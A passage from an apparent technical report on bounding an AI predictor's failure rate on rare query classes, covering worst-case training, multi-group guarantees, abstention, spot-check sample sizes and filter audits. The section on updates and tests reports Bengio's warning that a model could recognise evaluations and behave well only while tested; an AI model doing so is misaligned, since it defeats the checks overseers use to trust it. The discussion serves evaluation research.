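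Their algorithm picks about half of its training examples uniformly at random. For the rest, it favours examples on which the classifier has done badly so far.

They then ask how much data this takes when a small share p of the examples comes from a rare distribution and the rest from a typical one. The goal is an error rate of at most e on both. Their theorem assumes that some available classifier is always right and that training finds one with no mistakes on the training data. The goal is then met with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of training examples is at least a constant times

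[V · ln(1/e) + ln(1/δ)]/e + [V′ · ln(1/c) + ln(1/δ)]/(c · p).

V is the VC dimension of the available classifiers, a standard measure of their flexibility. V′ is the VC dimension of the smaller set of classifiers whose error on typical examples is at most e. The number c is such that every classifier in the smaller set has an error on rare examples of either at most e or more than c.

The theorem helps when a model can learn most of what the rare examples require from typical ones. In Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's example, a face detector learns about eyes, noses and mouths from ordinary photographs. It then learns which of these features a face must have from a few odd images, such as a watermelon that seems to have eyes. In a simplified version of the example, every wrong rule fails on at least an eighth of the rare images, so c is 1/8.

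In an invented case, V = 1,000, V′ = 10, c = 1/8, e = 1 per cent and p = 1 in 100,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, collecting enough rare examples to learn the rare distribution from scratch would take V/(p · e), or 10 billion examples in total, of which 100,000 are rare. The theorem reduces this to about 8 million, of which 80 are rare. But a class ten times rarer would still need almost ten times as much data.

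Shalev-Shwartz had himself helped formalise an argument against this kind of training in 2008. The argument was that beyond a certain point, lowering the training loss further makes no difference on new examples, because sampling noise outweighs the improvement. His later paper with Wexler gives a counterexample with two kinds of point. In one version, common points are at (0.01, 1) and rare points, 1 in every 1,000, are at (0.01, −0.02). Each kind also has a mirror image with the opposite label, and the classifier must separate the labels with a straight line through the origin.

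Every correction from a common point moves the line the wrong way for the rare ones, and it takes about 40 corrections from rare points to make up for it. Ordinary training, which draws examples at random, needs around 40,000 steps to draw that many rare points. Until then, the classifier gets every rare point wrong, yet its average error is only 0.1 per cent. In this example, the number of steps needed grows in proportion to 1,000 × 100 for ordinary training, and roughly in proportion to 1,000 + 100 for maximum-loss training.

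Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler also trained a small neural network to detect faces, using only images that a network of the same design could classify correctly. Maximum-loss training made no mistakes on the training images after 30 passes through the data. Ordinary training still had an error of 0.13 per cent after 14,000 passes. On new images, the error was 0.14 per cent with maximum-loss training and 0.35 per cent with ordinary training. These figures cover all the images, so they are only indirect evidence about rare ones.

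A single mislabelled example can ruin this kind of training. One remedy is to train on a small random subsample, which will probably contain some rare examples but no mislabelled ones. In the paper's numerical example, this works with 97 per cent probability if rare examples outnumber mislabelled ones by about 4,600 to one.

A more basic problem is that minimising the maximum log loss can favour the wrong probability. Suppose 1 per cent of the mixtures that fit a description are toxic, and the training data contains both toxic and harmless cases. The best answer is 1 per cent, but an answer of 50 per cent gives the smallest maximum loss. Avoiding this requires minimising the largest excess loss, meaning the loss beyond that of the best answer, and the developer can't calculate that without knowing the posterior probabilities. Maximum-loss training is therefore better suited to questions whose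 answers are certain.

### Limiting the loss of the worst subpopulation

Training can limit the loss of every subpopulation above a minimum size, which is a compromise between limiting the average loss and limiting the maximum. Li and colleagues measure this loss with the conditional value at risk. If every class that makes up at least 5 per cent of queries has an average excess loss of at most 0.01 nats, then at most 10 per cent of the answers in any such class can be bad, meaning that their excess loss is at least 0.1 nats.

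Classes smaller than 5 per cent also get some protection, because the developer can add other queries to them until they reach that size. But the bound becomes vacuous at a mass of 0.5 per cent, only half the critical mass for an ε of 0.001. Protecting the household-product questions would require a minimum class size close to 1 in 100,000.

This loss is hard to measure because one answer doesn't show a model's expected loss on similar cases. Li and colleagues first train a second model to predict the loss from attributes the developer chooses, such as a patient's age and race. On separate data, they average the predictions over the share of cases with the highest predicted losses, then correct for the gap between predicted and actual losses in those cases. They then swap the two sets of data, repeat this and average the results.

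One experiment compared four models that sorted satellite images into 62 kinds of land use. All four were about 60 per cent accurate on held-out images from before 2014. One had the lowest average loss, but a model based on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, had a lower loss on the worst subpopulations. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model was right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the model with the lowest average loss. For images from Africa, the region where all four did worst, the figures were 38 and 31 per cent. Choosing the model with the lower loss on the worst subpopulations would therefore have given the better model without any data from the later period.

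The method needs far more data for small classes. The error bounds in Li and colleagues' analysis are inversely proportional to the minimum class size, and at best they shrink with the square root of the number of examples. Even at that rate, lowering the minimum from 5 per cent to 1 in 100,000 would take 25 million times as much data to keep the same bound. The bounds may be pessimistic, but a sample with no household-product questions can't show how well a model answers them.

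This procedure only evaluates a finished model. Li and colleagues note that an earlier method trains models on the worst-subpopulation loss, but with n examples it has to solve a problem with n² variables at every step. They add that the method doesn't scale to deep networks, which can overfit the training data.

For a probabilistic predictor, the measured loss includes the target's entropy as well as the predictor's error. Football results would therefore look like a subpopulation the predictor handles badly, even if it matched the posterior on all of them. Understating a 1 per cent risk a hundredfold, however, would add little to the measured loss.

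### Guaranteeing a list of groups

Multicalibration is one of several guarantees for many groups at once that researchers on algorithmic fairness have developed. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues studied it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). A multicalibrated predictor's probabilities approximately match actual frequencies within every group on a list. For example, if it gives some members of a group a 20 per cent chance of repaying a loan, about 20 per cent of them do. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists for any collection of large groups and need be only slightly more complex than a description of the groups.

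However, a calibrated predictor can still make serious errors on individual queries. If 0.5 per cent of household mixtures are toxic, a predictor could answer 0.5 per cent every time and be perfectly calibrated for the group. A guardrail that blocks only mixtures with a predicted risk above 1 per cent would then let every toxic mixture through.

Rothblum and Yona, in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability* (2021), studied a guarantee on errors instead. *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM* (2023) describes it as requiring a single predictor to do nearly as well on each listed group as a predictor trained specifically for that group. The guarantee helps only if some permitted predictor does well on the group.

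Such guarantees require more samples for smaller groups. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives an algorithm that needs roughly (d_G + d_H)/t² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d_G and d_H are the VC dimensions of the groups and the predictors, and t is an upper limit on the product of each group's excess error and its mass. Limiting a group's excess error to 1 per cent therefore requires setting t to 1 per cent of the group's mass.

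Okoroafor also considers an easier case, in which each query belongs to at most k groups, the developer can list those groups, and every group has a predictor that is always right on it. This case takes roughly (d_H + ln k)/t samples. The table gives the number of samples per unit of d_G + d_H in the general case and per unit of d_H + ln k in the easier one.

| Mass of the smallest group | t for an excess error of 1% | Samples per unit, general case | Samples per unit, easier case |
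|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 100 million | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.00001 | 10 billion | 100,000 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.0000001 | 100 trillion | 10 million |

In the general case, a group ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many samples, because the bound multiplies a group's error by its share of the queries. This probably overstates what one small group needs. The usual formula for a single group requires about 10,000 samples from that group per unit of complexity to reach an error of 1 per cent, and a billion random queries would contain that many household-product questions. *Shaky Prepend* (2026) presents an algorithm that limits the loss within each group and claims a better dependence on group size.

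Adding more groups to the list requires far fewer extra samples than adding smaller ones. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the error must grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups, even with only two candidate predictors. At that rate, going from a million groups to a trillion would double the number of samples needed for the same error. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) shows that multicalibration is possible with a number of samples that also grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But even a short list can require many samples. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves its lower bound with a number of groups that grows only as the fourth power of the logarithm of 1 over the error.

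Some developers care about only one group. The guarantee in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) holds with high probability for each group separately, but not for all groups at once. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) achieves the best possible rate in the easier case where every group has a predictor that is always right on it. This result requires that the group be chosen without regard to the training sample. The household-product questions meet this condition because they are dangerous for reasons unrelated to the sample. An attacker would violate it by searching the finished predictor for a group it handles badly.

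Protecting against that attacker takes more data. *The price of multi-group transductive learning* (2026) proves that guaranteeing all groups at once multiplies the main term in the number of samples needed by at least ln(1/t), up to a constant. For the household-product questions, ln(1/t) is about 16.

### Declining to answer

The methods so far try to improve the predictor's answers. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) instead lets a classifier refuse some queries, and gives a guarantee that holds even if the queries in use look nothing like the ones in training.

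The Rejectron algorithm starts with n labelled training examples and n unlabelled queries from actual use. It first trains a classifier in the ordinary way. It then looks for a second classifier that agrees with the first on all the training examples but disagrees on many of the queries. The training data can't show which of the two is right, so the algorithm refuses every query on which they disagree. It repeats this search until every classifier that agrees with the first on the training examples also agrees with it on all but a small share of the queries the algorithm still answers.

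This works because the true rule also fits the training data. If the first classifier were wrong on many of the queries it still answered, the true rule would disagree with it on those queries, and the algorithm would refuse more of them.

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, at most a share 2r of the queries in use get wrong answers, and the classifier refuses at most a share r of queries like those in training, where

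r = √[8d · ln(2n)/n] + 8 · ln(16/δ)/n

and d is the VC dimension of the set of possible rules. For d = 10, δ = 0.01 and a million examples of each kind, r is 3.4 per cent. At most 6.8 per cent of the queries in use then get wrong answers.

The refusal rate in use can exceed r by up to the total variation distance between the query distributions in training and in use. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no queries in common. If a tenth of the queries in use are of an entirely new kind and the rest are like those in training, the classifier refuses at most 13.4 per cent. If all the queries are new, it could refuse all of them.

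The error limit is still an average over the queries in use, so, like ε, it gives no guarantee for a class as rare as the household-product questions. To protect that class, the developer could run the algorithm on a batch of only those questions. Collecting a million of them at 10,000 a day would take 100 days, but nobody would have to label them. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to protect several distributions at once by blending them. Protecting nine classes as well as ordinary queries this way would take roughly 100 times as many examples.

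These drawbacks are partly unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some sets of rules, every algorithm's combined error and refusal rate is at least a constant times √(d/n), so halving this minimum takes four times as much data. They also assume that the true rule is one of those the algorithm considers and that it stays the same after training. If the best available rule is wrong on 1 per cent of queries, no algorithm can guarantee that its error rate and refusal rate will both be below 3.5 per cent.

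One experiment trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters and tested them on a mixture that was half capitals. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides what to refuse without looking at the new queries, had an error rate of 0.8 per cent, but it refused 46 per cent of the mixture and 21 per cent of ordinary lower-case letters. SelectiveNet failed when half the test set consisted of near-copies of a few letters that a classifier had misread. A simple version of the new algorithm kept both errors and refusals low, because thousands of near-identical queries look suspicious as a group.

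The guardrail for Scientist AI can also withhold an answer, but only when the predictor itself estimates a high risk. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious choice, and say that cases where it is risky need separate analysis. Withholding could be risky, for example, when someone has already inhaled gas from mixing two cleaning products and needs an answer quickly.

### What the developer has to know in advance

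The table compares the five methods by what each requires for a rare class.

| Method | Must the developer name the class? | Must they have correct answers for it? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| More weight in training | Yes | Yes, or another valid training signal | A low ε on the new mixture of queries |
| Maximum-loss training | No | Yes, for enough examples in the training data | Very few wrong labels, and questions with certain answers |
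| Worst-subpopulation loss | No | Yes, in the data used for testing | A minimum size no larger than the class, and attributes that distinguish it |
| Guarantees for listed groups | Yes, or a family of groups that includes it | Yes, in numbers that grow as the class shrinks | A permitted predictor that does well on the class |
| Abstention | Only if the class is rare in use | No | Many queries from use, and a true rule that the algorithm considers |

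Abstention is the only method that doesn't need correct answers from the class, which could make it useful when a new cleaning product goes on sale after training. But Rejectron can't be used until questions about the product arrive, and some people may act on bad answers in the meantime. Refusing every question that names an unfamiliar product would work from the first day, but it would give no guarantee about wrong answers to other questions and would turn away people who had already mixed the products.

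## Sample sizes for random spot-checks

A developer can also draw household-product questions at random, ask a chemist to grade the predictor's answers, and use the number of bad ones to put an upper bound on the failure rate for that class. If 299 randomly drawn questions all get good answers, the developer can rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This is practical if the developer already has a supply of these questions, but finding 299 of them by sampling from everything users ask would take about 30 million draws.

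### The rule of three

Suppose a share r of the class gets bad answers, and the developer draws m queries at random from the class. Each answer is good with probability 1 − r, so all m are good with probability (1 − r)^m. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − r)^m = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m.

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is 2.996 and, for small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this rule of three to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for interpreting reports of complication-free operations on more than 30 patients.

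If some answers are bad, the Clopper-Pearson method extends the same reasoning. With one failure, the upper limit is the r at which the chance of seeing at most one is 5 per cent:

(1 − r)^m + m · r · (1 − r)^(m − 1) = 0.05.

The table gives the number of checks needed for three upper limits.

| Upper limit on the class failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
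| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The developer has to choose the number of checks in advance. Someone who plans 299 checks, sees one failure and continues to 473 gives the predictor a second chance to pass. A predictor with a failure rate of exactly 1 per cent would pass this two-stage test 7.6 per cent of the time, instead of 5 per cent.

Statistical software can also give a slightly different limit. A 95 per cent interval usually leaves a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end. When there are no failures, the lower end is 0 and can't be wrong, so the interval actually gives 97.5 per cent confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. The interval's upper end is about 3.7/m, or 1.2 per cent after 299 good answers.

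Good predictors will also often fail the test. A predictor with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the limit, would give at least one bad answer in 299 checks about 26 per cent of the time.

Whether a 1 per cent failure rate is low enough depends on the harm. It still allows 100 bad household-product answers a day. If each has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a death as before, that is an average of 3.65 deaths a year. To limit the average to one death per century, the developer would need a failure rate below 1 in 36,500, and showing that takes about 109,000 checks without a failure.

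### Drawing from all traffic

Now suppose the developer draws from all queries, and the class has mass p. A random query is a class member with a bad answer with probability r · p. If N draws turn up no such query, the rule of three limits r · p to 3/N. The number of draws needed to support a target rate r is therefore about

N = 3/(r · p).

A class ten times rarer requires ten times as many random draws, just as it requires an ε ten times smaller in the Markov bound. The table shows the draws required for different classes, and its last column assumes a billion queries a day.

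| Class mass (p) | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one member | Average draws for a 1% limit | Time to receive that many queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 30,000 | 2.6 seconds |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 300,000 | 26 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 million | 43 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 300 billion | 300 days |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 300 trillion | 820 years |

In the third row, 30 million draws contain about 300 household-product questions on average, but the number varies from sample to sample. The developer would need about 33 million draws to be 95 per cent sure of getting at least 299.

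This is much easier to achieve than the ε of 0.00000001 that the Markov bound requires for the same limit. The queries arrive in under an hour, and the chemist has to grade only 299 answers. Most of the work is recognizing the class members. If a person took ten seconds to decide whether each query was about household products, 33 million queries would take about 46 working years. A filter could do this faster but might miss some members.

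A developer with many classes to protect needs more checks for each one. If 20 classes all had a failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one would pass its 299 checks by luck would be about 64 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence that all of 1,000 classes have failure rates below 1 per cent, each class needs 986 checks without a failure instead of 299.

The opposite mistake is to add up the separate limits. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining rule-of-three limits gives a more pessimistic result than the stated 5 per cent level. If 1,000 equally common classes each pass 299 checks, the 299,000 good answers together limit the average failure rate across the classes to 0.001 per cent. Averaging the 1,000 separate limits would give 1 per cent, a thousand times higher.

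### Why the average test loss doesn't show the failure

An extra loss of 0.1 nats on every household-product question raises the average loss by only 0.000001 nats. This increase would be hard to detect even on a very large test set, so the developer can't easily use the average to avoid identifying which questions belong to the class.

Losses vary a great deal from query to query, since even a perfect predictor loses more on a coin toss than on a certainty. Suppose their standard deviation is 1 nat. The standard error of an average over N queries is then 1/√N, and for the shift to equal two standard errors,

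2/√N = 0.000001, so N = 4 trillion.

That is about 11 years of traffic. Even then, the measured shift would be less than two standard errors about half the time. The developer would also have to know, to within a fraction of a millionth of a nat, what the average loss would have been without the failure.

Comparing two predictors on the same queries removes much of the noise. If one is known to handle the class well, and the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, the required sample falls to 10 billion queries, or ten days of traffic. But the comparison still wouldn't show which queries caused the difference. If the failing predictor were better by 0.000001 nats on average over all other queries, that advantage would cancel out its extra loss on the class.

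If a rare class makes up a fraction p of queries, failures on that class shift the average loss by an amount proportional to p. The standard error falls only with the square root of the sample size, so the number of queries needed to detect the shift grows with 1/p². Finding a failure by grading individual answers takes a number of queries proportional to 1/p. A sample of 300,000 queries would probably contain a household-product question, and if the predictor failed on the whole class, grading that answer would reveal a failure.

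### Aircraft software and driverless cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a control system with a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail once every 10 billion hours on average, so testers running one copy would wait an average of more than a million years to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

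These figures assume that the system handles ten inputs a second and that testing is no faster than real use. Butler and Finelli also considered a system that receives one input a day. If each test took a tenth of a second, the wait with one copy would fall to 1.3 years. A predictor is closer to this case, since a developer can run many queries at the same time. But Butler and Finelli note that someone must also check whether each answer is correct, so a test often takes much longer than running the program. For the household-product questions, the chemist's time limits testing more than computing time does.

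Finding and fixing errors doesn't avoid the long wait. Butler and Finelli studied a program whose failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to 0.08 per cent as programmers removed six bugs. Extrapolating the trend, they calculated that the program would meet the aircraft standard after programmers had removed 23 bugs, but the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why progress in removing faults slows down. Common faults tend to show up first, so the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to find. In one set of test data, the average time between failures rose by a factor of 3.6 while total testing time rose by a factor of nearly 12. A developer who corrects the bad answers found in random samples of traffic will probably see the same pattern, with the rarest classes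 corrected last.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a failure-free test implies about the future. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees the software run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run without failure so far has an even chance of running as long again without failure. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer needs to have already seen a billion hours without one. By the same reasoning, if the predictor answered all of a day's 10,000 household-product questions well, there would be about a 50 per cent chance of at least one bad answer among the next 10,000.

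In the best-known calculation of this kind, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they were as safe as human drivers in the United States, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the zero-failure rule, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 about 12.5 years of driving day and night. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or roughly 400 years for the same fleet.

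*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that models used for such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes a method for up to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact zero-failure formula. The 8.8-billion-mile figure does use a normal approximation, but this should be reasonably accurate with 96 expected deaths.

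Kalra and Paddock found that the method is practical for more common events. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

### Using prior evidence

A 95 per cent upper limit of 1 per cent means that a predictor with a failure rate above 1 per cent would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. It doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. To give a probability for the failure rate itself, a developer needs a prior, which is a view formed before the test about which rates are likely. Good prior evidence can reduce the number of checks needed.

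But someone testing a predictor can rarely justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most some goal, g. It then uses the prior that fits this statement but gives the least support to the claim.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) applies this to Kalra and Paddock's question. In its example, engineers aimed for cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that they succeeded needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that the cars are at least as safe as humans. An assessor who is only 10 per cent confident that they succeeded needs 476 million, more than the 275 million from the classical rule.

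The calculation is short when there are no failures. If θ is the prior confidence in the goal, the worst prior puts θ exactly at g and the rest just above r, the limit the developer wants to support. After m good answers, the confidence that the failure rate is at most r is

θ(1 − g)^m / [θ(1 − g)^m + (1 − θ)(1 − r)^m].

The table applies this to the household-product questions, with a goal of 0.01 per cent and a limit of 1 per cent.

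| Prior confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.01% | Good answers needed for 95% confidence in a 1% limit |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 76 |
| 50% | 296 |
| 10% | 517 |
| 1% | 758 |

A developer who starts 95 per cent confident doesn't need to test at all, so the method is reliable only if there are good reasons for the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest that, for cars, confidence might come from simulations or from a simple backup system that engineers can verify separately. The predictor's record on other questions would be weaker evidence, since language models often do worse on rare subjects.

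A record of successful past projects doesn't justify much confidence either. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has met its goal n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If ten earlier predictors all met the 0.01 per cent goal, the probability that the next one will meet it is about 92 per cent. Even this figure assumes that the new predictor resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

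Other prior evidence could reduce the testing further. Questions in a narrow class often depend on the same piece of knowledge, so a developer might believe that the predictor either handles nearly all of them well or fails on at least half. If the developer gives these two possibilities even odds, five good answers would be enough for 95 per cent confidence that the predictor handles nearly all of them well. This works only if the developer can justify ruling out the failure rates in between. The conservative method needs 296 good answers because it allows for a failure rate just above 1 per cent.

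Statisticians disagree about whether to use the most pessimistic prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative", and that upper limits chosen for caution can backfire when people use them in later calculations. For example, a developer deciding whether to spend money on chemistry training or on another class needs realistic estimates of both failure rates. The paper also warns that priors meant to be neutral can give different estimates. After 299 good answers, a uniform prior gives an average of 33 bad household-product answers a day, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 17. The 95 per cent upper limit would be 100.

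A prior is also conservative only for a particular claim, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) emphasize in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They looked for the lowest probability that software would handle a given number of future requests without failing. The worst prior for that claim favours a failure rate low enough for the software to have passed the test but high enough to cause failures later, instead of putting its remaining weight just above a limit such as 1 per cent. A developer who wants to know whether tomorrow's 10,000 answers will all be good therefore can't reuse the prior from the table.

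### When checks are not independent

All these calculations assume that the checks are independent. Random draws satisfy this even if the predictor's errors share a cause, because each draw has the same chance of landing on a bad answer. But developers often sample in more convenient ways, such as reading whole conversations or a single afternoon's queries. If an afternoon's questions are mostly about one product, a predictor that fails on a different product could easily pass.

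Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model of such clusters, in which λ is the probability that the next check fails if the last one did. With a failure rate r, the chance of m good answers in a row is

(1 − r) · [1 − (1 − λ) · r/(1 − r)]^(m − 1).

The table gives the results for a predictor with a failure rate of 1 per cent.

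| Chance that another failure follows a failure (λ) | Chance of passing 299 checks | Checks needed to lower that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent checks) | 5% | 299 |
| 50% | 22% | 591 |
| 90% | 73% | 2,956 |

With strong clustering, 299 good answers are therefore weak evidence. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". Their method takes an assessor's stated confidence in independence and calculates the worst case. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect.

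More testing can reduce confidence in a predictor even when every answer checked is good, as Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows. Suppose a developer does all their checks in one week and considers two possibilities. The first, with a prior probability of 90 per cent, is that the predictor has independent failures at a rate of 0.01 per cent. The second is that all its answers are good in 95 per cent of weeks, but in the other 5 per cent a new product is in the news and the predictor answers everything about it badly. The chance of a week without failures is 95 per cent under the second possibility, however many answers the developer checks, but it shrinks with each check under the first. After 10,000 good answers in one week, confidence in the first possibility, which describes the better predictor, has fallen from 90 to 78 per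 cent. Spreading the checks over many weeks would solve this problem.

The questions in a test set can also be too alike. If a developer writes 30 questions and rewords each ten times, the 300 checks may give little more information than 30, which support a limit of only about 10 per cent. Recent guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*). NIST advises evaluators to state which they are estimating, because each requires a different way of calculating the uncertainty.

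A spot-check estimates accuracy across a whole class of questions, so its questions have to be a random sample from that class. OpenAI's mental health conversations are not a random sample, because they are deliberately difficult.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a statistical model that estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences in question difficulty. In tests on 22 language models and three popular benchmarks, it could estimate generalized accuracy with less uncertainty than simpler methods. It is less useful for a rare class with no observed failures, because the scores then have no variation to analyse. A separate NIST draft on automated benchmarks, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes its practices as preliminary.

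### Errors in grading

The chemist grading the answers may also make mistakes. If the chemist misses 20 per cent of bad answers, the developer needs 373 checks instead of 299 to support a limit of 1 per cent. In general, if a grader catches a share s of bad answers, the limit after m checks is about 3/(s · m).

The developer can estimate s by mixing in answers known to be bad. If 59 are planted and the graders catch them all, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5 per cent on the share they miss. However, the planted answers have to resemble the predictor's real mistakes. An automated grader trained on the same web pages as the predictor might make the same error, such as classing two products as safe to mix when they are not. It could catch every planted error about other products and still approve every bad answer about these two, however many it checked.

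A grader can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly marks 1 per cent of good answers as bad, a perfect predictor has only a 5 per cent chance of passing all 299 checks. A second grader can easily review the marked answers from a few hundred checks. But if an automated grader read all 30 million answers in the traffic sample and wrongly marked 1 in 1,000, there would be about 30,000 false alarms to review. If the predictor failed on 1 per cent of household-product questions, the sample would contain only about three of those failures.

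Grading is hardest when the right answer is a small probability. If the predictor reports a risk of 0.01 per cent and no harm follows, the true risk could still have been 1 per cent. A grader who can't calculate the risk independently has to wait for more outcomes. If the true risk is 1 per cent, there is still a 5 per cent chance of seeing no harm in 299 cases, so detecting the error could take hundreds of real cases, some of them harmful.

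### Updates and models that recognize tests

A spot-check applies to the version of the predictor that the developer tested. Zhao and colleagues note that a fatal crash in testing would probably lead engineers to redesign the car, which could make the existing data obsolete. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a correction may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the software. In their view, the only apparent way to become confident in the corrected version is to run it for a long time without seeing a failure from the correction.

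The developer of a predictor can save some of this work by running the old questions through the new version and grading only the answers that changed. This is valid as long as nobody has used those questions to train or choose the new version. If a spot-check finds a bad answer and the developer trains on that question, a good answer to it next time is very weak evidence about the rest of the class. The old sample also becomes less representative as users' questions change.

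In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio calls current safety evaluations "spot checks" and warns that an AI system could recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. If a model recognized 90 per cent of the checks and always answered those well, only the other 10 per cent would provide evidence about its behavior outside tests. The developer would then need about 2,990 checks to get as much evidence as 299 unrecognized checks would give. If the model recognized every check, no number would be enough.

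Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. Their own training method, which ignores the consequences of the predictor's answers, should remove any incentive for the predictor to behave differently in tests. But passing a test can't confirm that the method has worked, because a model that detected the test and adjusted its behaviour would also pass.

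One solution is to choose the checks from live traffic after the predictor has answered. The predictor then cannot detect which answers the developer will grade, but any bad answer the developer finds has already reached a user. Running logged questions through an unreleased version avoids this harm, although details such as an old date could still reveal that they are part of a test.

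## Audits that search for the rare class

Reviewing about 30 million queries to find 299 about household products is wasteful, because about 99,999 in every 100,000 are about something else. A developer could use a fast filter, such as a keyword search or a small classifier, to select likely matches and have people review only those. This can make review about 900 times faster, but the result covers only the queries that the filter can detect.

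### Filters and the questions they miss

Suppose a filter flags 90 per cent of household-product questions (its sensitivity) and 0.1 per cent of all other queries (its false-positive rate). Other queries are so much more common that they still make up more than 99 per cent of what it flags. To get 299 household-product questions, the developer must run the filter on about 33 million queries and have people review the roughly 33,500 it flags. At ten seconds per query, the review takes about 93 hours. Without a filter, people would have to review 30 million queries, which would take about 42 working years.

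If all 299 answers are good, the zero-failure rule limits the failure rate to 1 per cent, but only among questions that the filter would flag. The predictor could still fail on every question in the tenth of the class that the filter misses, so the limit for the whole class is 10.9 per cent, or 1,090 bad answers a day.

The questions a filter misses may also be the hardest for the predictor. Someone who asks about "the blue stuff for the toilet" doesn't name a chemical, so a keyword filter misses the question and the predictor has less information to use. If the filter is itself a language model trained on the same text as the predictor, a gap in that text could affect both.

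A more sensitive filter usually raises more false alarms. The table compares three invented filters. Its last column shows how many unflagged queries people would have to check, finding no household-product questions, to confirm the filter's sensitivity with 95 per cent confidence.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Flagged queries to review | Limit on the class failure rate | Unflagged queries to check |
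|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 33,500 | 10.9% | 3 million |
| 99% | 1% | 302,000 | 2.0% | 30 million |
| 99.9% | 10% | 3 million | 1.1% | 300 million |

Confirming that a filter catches 99 per cent of the class therefore takes about as many checks as sampling all traffic without a filter. Even with that many checks, a filter that catches exactly 99 per cent would pass only 5 per cent of the time.

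*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labelling flagged items, however many, gives no information about how many relevant items the filter missed. It also proves that to rule out m or more missed items among N₀ unflagged ones, an audit has to inspect roughly N₀/m of them, even if it chooses each item based on earlier results. For a billion queries a day, ruling out 1,000 or more missed questions takes on the order of a million checks, or 3 million for 95 per cent confidence.

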